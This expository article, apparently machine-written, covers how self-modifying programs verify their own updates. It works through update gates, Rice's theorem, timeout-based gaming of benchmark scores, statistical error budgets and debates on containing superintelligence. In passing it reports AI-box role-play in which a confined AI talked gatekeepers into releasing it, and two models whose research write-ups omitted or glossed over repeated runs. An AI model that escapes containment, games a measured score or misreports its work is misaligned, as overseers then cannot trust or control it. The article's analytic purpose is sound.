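# How far a system can verify its own components and its own modifications

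## A system that must approve changes to itself

Self-modifying software can alter its own program while in service. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy divides it into three levels. Software at the first level changes without getting better at anything, such as a polymorphic virus that rewrites its own code. Software at the second tunes its performance within a fixed framework. The third and most ambitious level, recursive self-improvement, would increase a system's own capacity to improve. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use this scale in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the third level.

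Any self-modifying system needs a way to decide which changes to accept. In computing, verifying a program means establishing that it does what a precise description requires. Engineers usually verify one program with the help of another. When the program being verified also contains the verifier, part of the engineering problem becomes a problem of logic, and some results in logic place hard limits on what the system can verify.

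The *update gate* is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change. It takes two inputs: p, the program now running, and q, a replacement proposed by a programmer, an outside tool or a part of the system itself. If the gate rejects q, p keeps running. If it accepts q, the system installs q as the *successor*, which then runs the gate on the next proposal.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) represents the gate as a function V(p, q) that must always finish and return 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. Regression test suites, automated code reviewers and reward models (models that score how good an output is) all fit this description. A gate that consults a person does not, because a person is not a computable procedure, so the paper's theorems about the limits of gates do not apply to human approval. V is also the same function in every round. In a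 system that can rewrite any part of itself, however, a proposal may replace V, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

A gate is *sound* if it never accepts a change that lacks the required property, and *complete* if it never rejects a change that has it. For Moser and colleagues, the required property is improvement. They assume a score J that measures a program's true quality, though J may be uncomputable. Soundness then means that whenever V(p, q) = 1, J(q) > J(p). Completeness means that whenever J(q) > J(p), V(p, q) = 1. The definitions also apply to a safety property such as "never deletes a user's file". A gate is unsound if it accepts even one update that deletes a user's file, and incomplete if it rejects even one that never does.

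Moser and colleagues point out that a gate that rejects every update is sound and one that accepts every update is complete. Either property is therefore easy to achieve alone, and knowing that a gate is sound is of little use until one also knows which updates it accepts.

If the gate wrongly rejects a faster program, the system stays at its current speed. Wrongly accepting a faulty program is more serious, because the system then runs that program and also uses it to decide whether to approve the next change.

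Most of the systems that modify themselves in 2026 are agents, programs in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results. Zhang and colleagues sort them by the layer they change: Self-Refine works on the text in the model's context, SkillRL builds a library of reusable skills, GENOME alters the model's numerical weights, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code that organises the agent's work. These systems judge changes by benchmarks and statistical estimates rather than proofs. At the large AI companies, models also help to build their successors. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automatic, but that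 humans remain involved and the overall process has not accelerated significantly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% of the total in April to 91% in September, while about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

### A scheduler and its parts

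Suppose a scheduler on a shared computer keeps a list of waiting jobs, each with a deadline. Every second, it sorts the list and starts the job at the top.

A *program* is a set of written instructions that a machine can carry out. The whole scheduler is a program, and a *component* is a part of a program with its own task. Four of the scheduler's components matter here. The ordering rule takes two jobs and picks the one that should go first, currently the one with the earlier deadline. The sorting routine applies that rule to the whole list. The update gate approves or rejects proposed changes, and it contains the fourth component, a proof checker.

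A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. For the sorting routine, it might require that the output list contain exactly the jobs in the input, and that no job come before another that the ordering rule puts ahead of it. Such a specification is easy to get wrong. If it doesn't require every job to be returned, a routine that discards them all and returns an empty list will satisfy it, since an empty list is never out of order. A proof that the routine meets this specification would be valid even though the routine loses every job.

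The specification above describes a *behavioural property*, one that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text is written. "Never loses a job" is behavioural, unlike "has fewer than two hundred lines", which a gate can check by counting. Users care about behaviour, but it is hard to check automatically, for reasons that go back to the halting problem, which is that no program can work out for every other program whether it will ever stop.

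The gate has less work to do if the proposer must supply the evidence for a change. A *certificate* is a proof or other evidence that comes with a change and that the gate can check with little computation. For example, a new sorting routine might come with a line-by-line derivation showing that it keeps every job. Finding such a derivation can take great ingenuity, but checking it only requires a *proof checker*, a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows the rules of a given logic. The scheduler's checker rejects a derivation at the first line that no rule allows, and it needs no facts about sorting to do this.

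Some evidence is harder to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to devise a new training technique. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which meant that random variation could make a useless method look better. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The best result, adjusted for the slower training it caused, was 15% of the gain from a human-authored paper, and the researchers had to check every result themselves. Such a write-up is a claim, and it could serve as a certificate only if the gate could easily detect the reruns.

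Even a guarantee backed by a checked proof has a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. When the scheduler accepts a sorting routine based on a proof, the trusted base includes the proof checker, the compiler that turns the routine into machine code, the processor that runs it and the wording of the specification. If a person approves the change instead of a proof checker, that person's judgement is part of the trusted base too.

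### Three replacements

Suppose the scheduler is asked to approve three changes to itself: (a) a faster sorting routine, (b) a new proof checker, and (c) a neural network to replace the earliest-deadline rule.

The sorting routine is the easy case because its specification fits in a sentence and the change doesn't modify the gate. Testing every input is still impractical. Twenty jobs can arrive in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, which would take some 77 years to test at a billion tests a second, and the list may be longer than twenty. But a proof can cover lists of every length, and sorting routines are short enough that students write such proofs as exercises. If the routine is wrong anyway, jobs run in the wrong order or go missing, and someone eventually complains.

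A new proof checker also has a short specification: accept a proof only if every step follows the rules. The old checker can examine a proof that the new one meets this specification. This case is harder because the part being replaced is also the part that approves the replacement, so a fault in the old checker may let through a bad new one. A bad checker does no visible damage at first, because every job still runs on time. The damage comes weeks later, when the checker approves another change that it should have refused, and by then the evidence points to that change instead of the checker.

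A problem also arises if the new checker's logic can prove things the old logic could not. To approve the checker on principle, the old system would need grounds for believing that whatever the new logic proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of the usual kind cannot establish this in general even about its own proofs.

The network is harder still to verify, because it has no specification. A *trained component* is a part produced by optimisation on data rather than written line by line. Here the data might be a year of past jobs, in the hope that the network will learn which ones people really need first. Nobody can state "the order people really need" precisely enough to prove anything about it, so even a flawless proof checker and sound logic are no help. If someone could state it that precisely, there would be much less reason to train a network.

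The network can also make the sorting routine fail its specification, even though nobody has changed the routine. The proof about the routine assumed that the ordering rule is consistent, meaning that if job A goes before B, and B before C, then A goes before C. Ordering by deadline always meets this condition, but a network that compares two jobs at a time may put A before B, B before C and C before A, and then no arrangement of the three meets the specification. The old proof contains no error, but it no longer applies, and a gate that examined only the component being replaced would miss this.

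### Three questions that run together

Someone who calls a self-modifying system "verified" may mean that a part meets its specification, that a property will survive the next change, or that whatever approves the changes can be trusted. Establishing one of these does not establish the other two, and treating them as the same claim causes a good deal of confusion.

Verifying a part means checking one version of it against its specification. The proof about the sorting routine fully establishes that this version of the routine follows the given ordering rule, assuming the trusted base is correct.

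Survival concerns a sequence of programs. It can fail because a later change removes an assumption, as the network did, or even when every change passes its own inspection. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each new program scores higher than the last on a benchmark with a time limit, while its true score falls. A gate that is sound and complete for that benchmark accepts every update. This can happen without any fault in the gate or cunning by the proposer. A builder who wants a property to last must therefore require that the successor be good and also that it carry a gate that will hold its own successor to the same standard. Otherwise, the guarantee may end one change later.

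The scheduler's log might list a thousand changes, each with a proof accepted by the checker. But a checker with a *soundness bug*, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement, could produce the same log. Having the checker verify a proof of its own correctness is a weak test, because a checker that accepts bad proofs might accept that one too. At least some of the confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a second checker that other people wrote independently, or a checker small enough for a person to read in full.

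The proposal for a new proof checker raises all three questions at once, which is probably why discussions of self-verification often fail to separate them. The new checker must be correct as written, it must hold later changes to the gate's standards, and the component that approves it is the one it will replace.

### The order of the difficulties

The builder of a gate that approves a system's changes to itself must first choose a property to check. For most behavioural properties, no automatic gate can be both sound and complete over all programs. The usual response is to test within fixed limits on time and number of cases, which gives firm answers only about the cases tried. A proof can cover the rest, but a proof about a program's text needs special care when the program can rewrite that text as it runs. Proofs are also hard to find, so it makes sense to leave that work to the proposer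 and accept only changes that come with a certificate. The system then rejects some good changes because nobody manages to prove them.

By this stage, verification depends almost entirely on the proof checker and the tools that build it, so the builder must consider how those can fail. Replacing the checker, or giving it a stronger logic, raises the question of whether the system can trust its own reasoning. The problem is larger when a system builds a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. The system cannot work through every conclusion the successor will reach, so it has to approve the successor's way of reaching them.

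Trained components come last because most of the earlier methods don't apply to them. Even without a proof that such a component is correct, the builder can still check each output as it appears and limit what a bad one can do. For the scheduler, that might mean using a short piece of ordinary code, itself proven correct, to start any job that is within an hour of its deadline, however the network ranked it.

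## What no automatic check can decide

An automatic check on the scheduler would have to answer questions such as whether a new routine ever loses a job. Even the halting problem, which looks simpler, has no general solution, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

No program can take any program p and any input x, always finish, and correctly report whether p stops on x. If such a program H existed, we could use it to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program p, it runs H to find out whether p would stop if given its own text as input. D goes into an endless loop if H reports that p would stop, and stops if H reports that p would run forever. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

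It is still easy to tell whether a program stops in many individual cases, such as a program that only prints one line. Running a program can confirm that it stops, but no amount of running can confirm that it never will.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial behavioural property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program has a given property of this kind.

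The proof shows that any such checker could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose the scheduler's gate could always tell whether a routine sorts every list of jobs correctly. For any program x and input w, we can write a routine that runs x on w, ignores the result, and then sorts the list it was given with a method already proven correct. This routine sorts every list correctly if x stops on w, and never returns anything if x doesn't stop. We could therefore use the gate to determine whether x stops on w, which no program can do for every x and w.

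The same construction works for any property that a program lacks if it never finishes. For a property that such a program has, like "never deletes a user's file", the new program instead runs x on w in isolation and then deletes a file, so it is safe only if x never stops on w.

Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes. A gate can still check whether a program stops within five steps on a particular input by running it for five steps.

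### Cohen's virus

Fred Cohen, who began the formal study of computer viruses, found the same limit. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) considered a detector that decides whether a program is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs. Suppose a program P runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector reports that P is not a virus. The detector is wrong either way, because P spreads if cleared and does nothing if flagged, which makes the flag a false alarm. The abstract of the journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), described defence against viruses as infeasible "in large classes of systems".

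The routine in the proof of Rice's theorem never runs the gate, whereas Cohen's program runs the detector and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. To build a program like Cohen's, an attacker needs a copy of the detector, and antivirus companies sell copies to anyone.

Antivirus software is still useful. Scanners that look for code from known viruses catch many of them but miss some new ones. Evans (2017) concluded in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that defenders should redefine the problem and look for methods that work well, even though none can be perfect.

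### A candidate that runs its own gate

Moser and colleagues apply Cohen's trick to update gates. They use a very simple score: J(p) is 1 if program p stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and J(p) is 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program p outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0 and any replacement that scores 1 is an improvement. Now consider a candidate q that runs the gate V on itself:

- if V(p, q) = 1, meaning the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0;
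- if V(p, q) = 0, meaning the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then J(q) = 0, so q is not an improvement and the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then J(q) = 1, so q is an improvement and the gate is not complete. Therefore, no gate that always finishes can be both sound and complete for this score, which is the paper's Theorem 1.

The recursion theorem, proved by the logician Stephen Kleene, shows that q can refer to its own text even though that text is unfinished when the reference is written. For any computable procedure f that turns one program text into another, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). Here, f pastes the text e into the template "compute V(p, e) and output the opposite", and the theorem supplies a program q that behaves as if the template contained q itself. On an ordinary computer, a program can do much the same by reading its own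 code from memory.

How a gate fails on q depends on whether the gate is sound or complete. A sound gate must reject q, and the rejection makes q an improvement, so the system loses a good update. A complete gate must accept q, so the system installs a program that outputs 0.

The result holds not only for the simple score but for any score that depends only on behaviour and takes at least two comparable values, such as an agent's expected reward in some environment. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, with the current program fixed, Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit update on which a given gate fails, and they also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

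A proposer that cannot learn about the gate could not build q, but this rules out only that construction. The routine in the proof of Rice's theorem contains no copy of the gate, so the question is still undecidable for a gate that must judge every possible program, even if the proposer has never seen its verdicts.

Finding one improvement is a weaker requirement than judging every candidate correctly, but by Theorem 2, no program that always finishes can meet it for every generator. A generator is a program that lists proposed replacements for the current program. The program that looks for the improvement, called a searcher, receives the current program and the generator's code. It must return one improvement from the list if there is one, and otherwise report that it found none. It may overlook other improvements.

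This time the trick is in the generator, which lists a candidate q first and the current program p in every later entry. When q runs, it computes what the searcher returns for this generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, then q is no improvement. If it doesn't, q scores 1 and is an improvement, but the searcher has either reported that there is none or returned p, which is no improvement on itself.

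### Coin flips, secrecy and memory

Proposition 1 of Moser and colleagues also rules out a gate that flips coins, even though q could no longer predict its verdict. This holds even if we tolerate some mistakes and ask only that the gate accept each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and every other change with probability at most 1/3. If the gate finishes whatever the coins show, then for any given p and q there are only finitely many sequences of flips to consider. An ordinary program can run the gate on every sequence, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate without coins, which is impossible by Theorem 1.

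Keeping the gate secret makes q harder to build, but q exists whether or not anyone can find it, so the gate is still not sound and complete. Secrecy protects against particular attackers, and this protection weakens over time because a proposer that sees which changes the gate accepts can gradually learn to predict its decisions.

A gate that stores earlier proposals and changes its standards over time still fails on some candidate in each state of its memory, because with that state fixed it is an ordinary gate. Splitting the work among several programs, such as a proposer, a reviewer and a coordinator, does not help either, because a single program can simulate them all.

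### What relaxing each assumption buys

The results depend on four assumptions: the gate must handle all programs, judge their behaviour over unlimited running time, always give an answer, and keep its chance of error below a fixed bound on every input. Relaxing any one of these assumptions makes useful gates possible.

When the possible programs are restricted, a few tests can settle what a program does on every input. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives conditions under which this works. In one example, each program reports whether a certain selection of the last three binary digits of a whole number adds up to an odd number. There are eight possible selections. Testing an unknown program on 1, 2 and 4 reveals its selection, and therefore its output on every whole number, because each of those three numbers has a 1 in just one of the three digits.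 Testing it on 3, 5 and 6 is not enough, because a program that uses the last two digits gives the same three answers as one that uses only the third from last, yet the two differ on 1.

Requiring every program to stop is not enough by itself to let a checker decide whether any two programs agree. Let program A output 0 on every number. Let program B output 1 on the number n if some other program x stops within its first n steps, and 0 if it doesn't. A and B always finish, and they agree on every number exactly when x never stops. A checker that could always tell whether two such programs agree would solve the halting problem. Similarly, Lu proves that no procedure can take any two programs that always stop and produce a finite set of tests sure to expose a difference if there is one. The tester in the example above could rely on three tests only because someone had already established what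 form the programs take.

Limiting the running time is the usual choice in practice. A gate can check whether a candidate outputs 1 within a million steps by running it for a million steps, but the result doesn't establish what the candidate would do after that.

A gate that doesn't have to answer every time can run a candidate and wait for good behaviour. For the simple score above, with the current program known to score 0, the gate can run q and accept it once it outputs 1. This gate eventually accepts every improvement and nothing else, but it waits forever on some candidates. Waiting can't confirm a safety property, such as never deleting a file, for a program that runs indefinitely. However long the gate watches without seeing a deletion, one could still happen later.

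Proposition 1 concerns the chance of error on every possible pair of programs, while a builder may care only about the updates a system is likely to meet. The theorems still allow a gate that is wrong about one typical update in a thousand. That error rate may rise if the proposer learns from the gate's verdicts and starts to send unusual updates. A builder can also allow errors in one direction only. A gate that rejects whatever it cannot confirm, such as one that demands a proof, can be sound, but it must miss infinitely many real improvements.

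### Finite machines

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable for them in principle. A machine with a fixed amount of memory and no further input has a limited number of possible states, and once it returns to an earlier state it will repeat itself forever. A checker can therefore run the machine for as many steps as it has states, and if the machine hasn't stopped by then, it never will.

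Even a small memory has too many states to check one by one. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which can take 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, different values. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need around 10²⁴⁴⁸ seconds to go through them all, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

About twice a computer's memory is enough to check it, because the checker needs room only for a copy of the machine and a counter that can count its states. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) overstates the memory needed when it says that checking a computer takes a much larger one, which then needs a still larger one to check it. The real obstacle is time. But the checker still needs more memory than the machine it checks, so a system cannot examine all of itself in this way.

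They recommend limiting the number of steps to about 2⁸⁰, instead of the 2^1,000,000 that a million bits of memory would allow. The fast computer above could run 2⁸⁰ steps in two weeks. For anything much larger, a checker has to reason about the program's text instead of stepping through its states.

### Do the theorems rule out safe AI?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to apply these results to AI. In the paper's scenario, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the result. To contain the machine, a safeguard would have to predict whether R will harm humans when given D, and block it if so. But R could be a program that runs an arbitrary program in isolation and, if that program stops, carries out a harmful routine. By the same logic as in the example of the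 deleted file, a safeguard that could predict harm in every case would solve the halting problem.

To extend the argument from this program to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any program, that D can include any input, and that R's language has an operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine. They accept that approximate answers are possible, with an error rate that is small but never zero. They reject restricting the machine to programs that people can verify, because they think helping with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change requires full generality.

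Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk disagreed in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Designers could also build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The researchers added that complex programs may still be hard to predict in practice and have unintended consequences.

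This is a good answer to the claim that safe superintelligence is mathematically impossible, but picking one particular program is not enough by itself. An interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives, is a single fixed program, and no method can predict what it will do with every piece of code. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* that any sufficiently expressive AI will show behaviour that nobody can predict. But a program can be unpredictable in some respects and safe in others. An interpreter with no means of deleting files will not delete one, whatever code it runs. Even in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, the arbitrary program runs in isolation and harms nobody, and all the harm comes from the routine that follows it. Designers can therefore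 forbid arbitrary code or limit what it can affect. The second option matters more for today's coding agents, which routinely run programs they have just written.

CSER's engineers can choose to write programs they know how to reason about, but an update gate has to handle whatever the proposer sends. The gate gains the same advantage only if the proposer sticks to programs that are easy to check or includes the reasoning with each program.

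Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to the argument on different grounds. Rice's theorem applies only if programs that compute the same thing always share the property in question, and Fox doubts that intelligence is such a property. If ChatGPT took a year to give each of the same answers, people would probably think it less intelligent. Fox proves that any non-trivial property with a built-in limit on time or memory falls outside Rice's theorem, because one can always make a program use more of either without changing its output. Containment may fall outside it too, because a machine could write a secret in its working memory, where an observer could read it, then erase it and give a harmless output.

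A property can be undecidable even if Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. For example, whether a machine has exactly n internal states and stops on every input depends partly on how the machine is built, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but no program can decide it for every n. Fox therefore claims only that it is an open question whether containment is decidable, but still expects it to be undecidable. One reason is a set of role-playing experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded the human gatekeeper to release it in three cases out of five. These experiments are evidence that containment can fail, but they don't show whether a program can decide if it will.

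Fox's objection also weakens the 2021 paper's argument about intelligence more than its proof about harm. Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can decide whether a machine is intelligent, and Fox has a point there. Their proof about harm relies directly on the halting problem. It would still hold with an extra condition on how the machine works, as long as the isolated program met that condition while it ran.

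### Building only from parts that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given judge function. They propose instead that designers start with a finite set of components and operations proven to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

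Their first requirement is that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network meets it, because each layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input is L bits long, a checker can try all 2^L inputs and apply the judge function to each output. This settles the question in principle, but even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs. They therefore suggest that the system run the judge function on each output as it is produced, and replace any rejected output with one known to be acceptable.

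Loops can destroy the halting guarantee. A language model produces text until it generates a marker that ends the output, and nothing ensures that it ever will. Developers therefore impose a maximum length, but an agent may call the model repeatedly in an outer loop that has no limit. Some methods for improving reasoning even stop the model from finishing and append the word "Wait". Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee with a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps, however the system behaves. They also suggest a reward that falls over time, but this is weaker because it works only if the system really does maximise that reward, which is another behavioural property to verify.

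Melo and colleagues also claim that if a system is guaranteed to halt, its other properties are decidable. The example of programs A and B shows that this can fail when the size of the inputs is unlimited, but the claim is right when that size is limited. They stress that a decidable question may still take far too long to answer, and that the answer may be that the system is misaligned.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the problem remains even if machines are finite. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee of this breadth, since it may turn itself into any finite configuration. But a system with a fixed amount of memory cannot reach every finite configuration.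 Its program is stored in that memory, so every successor it could install is already among the machine's possible states. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if the hardware can grow without limit. The stronger part of the reply is that a decidable problem can still take too long to solve. Chess, for example, has around 10⁴⁴ positions and is decidable in principle, but no computer can work through them all.

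### Safety after the next change

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its modified successor are either both safe or both unsafe. The theorem represents safety as a property of a program's behaviour, and self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns each program x into its successor, Φ(x). It assumes that programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour, that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status after an update.

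The paper also concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe successor, but its own example shows that this does not follow. In the example, a program is safe if it stops on every input, and the update rule replaces a program x with one that behaves like x on input 0 and runs forever on every other input. No successor is safe, so an algorithm can correctly answer "no" for every program known to be safe. The only undecidable question is whether x was safe to begin with.

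For some other update rules, the conclusion is true, and nobody can always predict whether safety will last, even with a guarantee that the current program is safe. Suppose the successor of x runs x on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops when x outputs 1. If x is program B from the earlier example, x always stops, but its successor stops only if B ever outputs 1, and deciding whether that happens is the halting problem again.

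None of this covers a system built to install only changes proven to keep the property. Suppose the scheduler starts safe, accepts a successor only with a valid proof that the successor is safe, and otherwise keeps its current program. Then no safe program has an unsafe successor, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. Safety lasts from one version to the next as long as the proof checker is sound and each successor keeps the proof requirement. The scheduler only has to check whether a particular proof is valid, not decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

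Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes, but maintains that the logical problem remains for systems that must supply proofs, because rechecking the system after each change gives no general guarantee of correctness. But requiring a proof also restricts the changes, because it rules out every good change that nobody manages to prove safe.

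The paper's argument against using one AI to supervise another has a similar gap. Gumbau Mezquita imagines a tower of supervisors, each at least as expressive as the system below it and each modifying itself under a rule that can make a safe program unsafe. No finite tower then gives a guarantee, because nothing verifies the supervisor at the top. The argument does not cover a proof checker, which can be a short program that never changes and can approve a system far more complex than itself without reproducing that system's behaviour.

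## Testing a change within fixed limits

A gate that tests candidates runs each one for a limited time and accepts it if it scores higher than the current program. The gate's builder sets three limits in advance: T, the number of steps each program may run; B, the number of proposals the gate will consider; and T_E, the number of steps the generator may spend on each proposal. Without T_E, a generator stuck in a loop would stall the gate forever.

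The score has to respect the time limit too. J_T(p) is the simple score from the previous section with one added condition: program p must output 1 within T steps. The gate then works as follows:

1. Run the current program p for at most T steps and record J_T(p).
2. Run the generator for at most T_E steps to get the next proposal. If it doesn't finish, skip that proposal.
3. Run the proposal for at most T steps and score it.
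4. If it scores higher than p, accept it and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, until B proposals have had their turn.

Moser and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that this procedure always finishes and that any program it accepts has a higher bounded score. The procedure also finds an improvement whenever the first B proposals include one and the generator produces all of them in time. The proof is short because the procedure consists of a finite number of runs, each of limited length. With 100 proposals and a limit of a million steps on every run, the gate needs at most about 201 million steps, which takes an ordinary computer about a second. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can compute them before it starts testing.

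The candidate q that ran the gate on itself and did the opposite no longer defeats the gate, because it runs out of time. Suppose q could finish in t steps, where t is at most T. In those t steps it would have to run the whole gate, which includes running q for t steps, and then act on the result. That takes more than t steps, so q cannot finish in time and scores 0. Guessing the verdict doesn't help either, because the gate bases its verdict on q's actual output. If q outputs 0 on the guess that the gate will accept it, the gate rejects it.

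### A measured score that rises while the true score falls

The guarantee covers only the bounded score. In Proposition 2, Moser and colleagues construct the series of harmful updates mentioned in the first section, and six tasks are enough to show how it works. A program earns a point for each task on which it outputs 1. Its true score counts every point it eventually earns, while its bounded score counts only those it earns within T steps.

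Let program p₀ solve all six tasks, but wait T + 1 steps before each answer. Each later program answers one more task at once and gets one more task wrong:

| Program | Quick correct answers (measured score) | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | All correct answers (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts p₁, p₂ and p₃ in turn because each has a higher measured score than the one before. The measured score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. None of these programs refers to the gate. A team that tunes software against a benchmark with a timeout could accidentally get the same result by replacing a slow method that solves the hard cases with a quick one that doesn't.

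Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the limit short for routine updates and occasionally re-testing with a longer one. A limit long enough to include the delay would give the four programs their true scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the system could go back to p₀ if it had kept a copy. Re-testing after every tenth update with ten times the limit roughly doubles the time spent on testing, although up to ten bad updates may go through before anyone notices.

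The longer limit has the same weakness as the shorter one, because a program can hide the same loss by waiting until just after the limit. A proposer may also learn when the long tests happen. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to that schedule.

### What a run without failures establishes

The gate can test every input to the bounded score above because there are only a few. The scheduler's sorting routine has far too many inputs to test them all, so the gate has to test a sample.

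Suppose a routine fails on a fraction r of the lists it receives in use, and the gate tests it on n lists drawn independently from the same source. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 tests, so 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. After n tests without a failure, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million tests.

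Even these bounds may be too weak for a part that runs constantly. The scheduler sorts its list every second, or 86,400 times a day. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 86 bad sorts a day, and one in a million would mean a bad sort about every twelve days.

The calculation also assumes that the test lists resemble those the scheduler will receive and that the gate detects every failure. A routine that loses a job only when the list has exactly 4,097 entries will pass any number of tests on shorter lists. If the scheduler moves to a busier computer, the old bound no longer applies, even though the routine hasn't changed.

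### An error budget for many updates

A self-modifying system makes this kind of judgement repeatedly. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad change, and the tests are independent. If the system tests 100 changes and all are bad, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If only ten are bad, the chance is still 40%. A single error can do lasting harm because later changes build on it.

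The usual remedy is to fix a total error budget δ and divide it among the tests. With a total of 5% and 100 tests, each test may have a 0.05% chance of wrongly passing a bad change. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% even if the tests are not independent.

If the number of updates is unknown, the shares can shrink with each test. One rule gives the k-th test a share of δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, so the total never exceeds δ.

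Smaller shares require more evidence, but the increase is modest in the simplest case. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, a test with a 5% chance of error needs about 3,000 clean runs. With a 0.05% chance of error it needs 7,600, and the hundredth test under the shrinking rule needs about 12,200. Needing more evidence becomes a serious problem when the gate cannot collect more data for later tests, or when the improvements are small compared with the noise.

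### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, built a gate based on such a budget and called it a Statistical Gödel Machine. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, but it uses a statistical test instead of a proof.

In the revised 2026 version of the work, each candidate first goes through a screening that takes little compute. If the candidate looks promising, the gate starts a confirmation test, which compares it with the current program on newly drawn cases. Every confirmation test uses up its share of the budget, whether or not the candidate passes, but screening uses none because it cannot approve anything. The chance that the system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement is then at most δ.

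This guarantee holds only if the objective stays fixed, the gate selects the candidate before drawing the confirmation cases, and the sampling matches the test's assumptions. It counts accepting a change that makes no difference as an error, and it does not limit how much damage a wrongly accepted change can do.

One of the tests in the 2025 version carried evidence over from one candidate to the next, so strong evidence for a good change could help the following candidate pass even if it was worse. In the revised version, each confirmation starts with no evidence.

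The first experiment in the revised version used programs that estimate the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. Each change altered the number of intervals. A program succeeded on a task if its error was within a set tolerance. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 sequences of updates. With a tolerance of 0.001, a gate that relied on screening alone accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of the sequences. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no such changes in any sequence, and its average final success rate was 77.66%, compared with 75.82% for screening alone, but it needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons. Zero errors in 2,000 sequences is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.19%.

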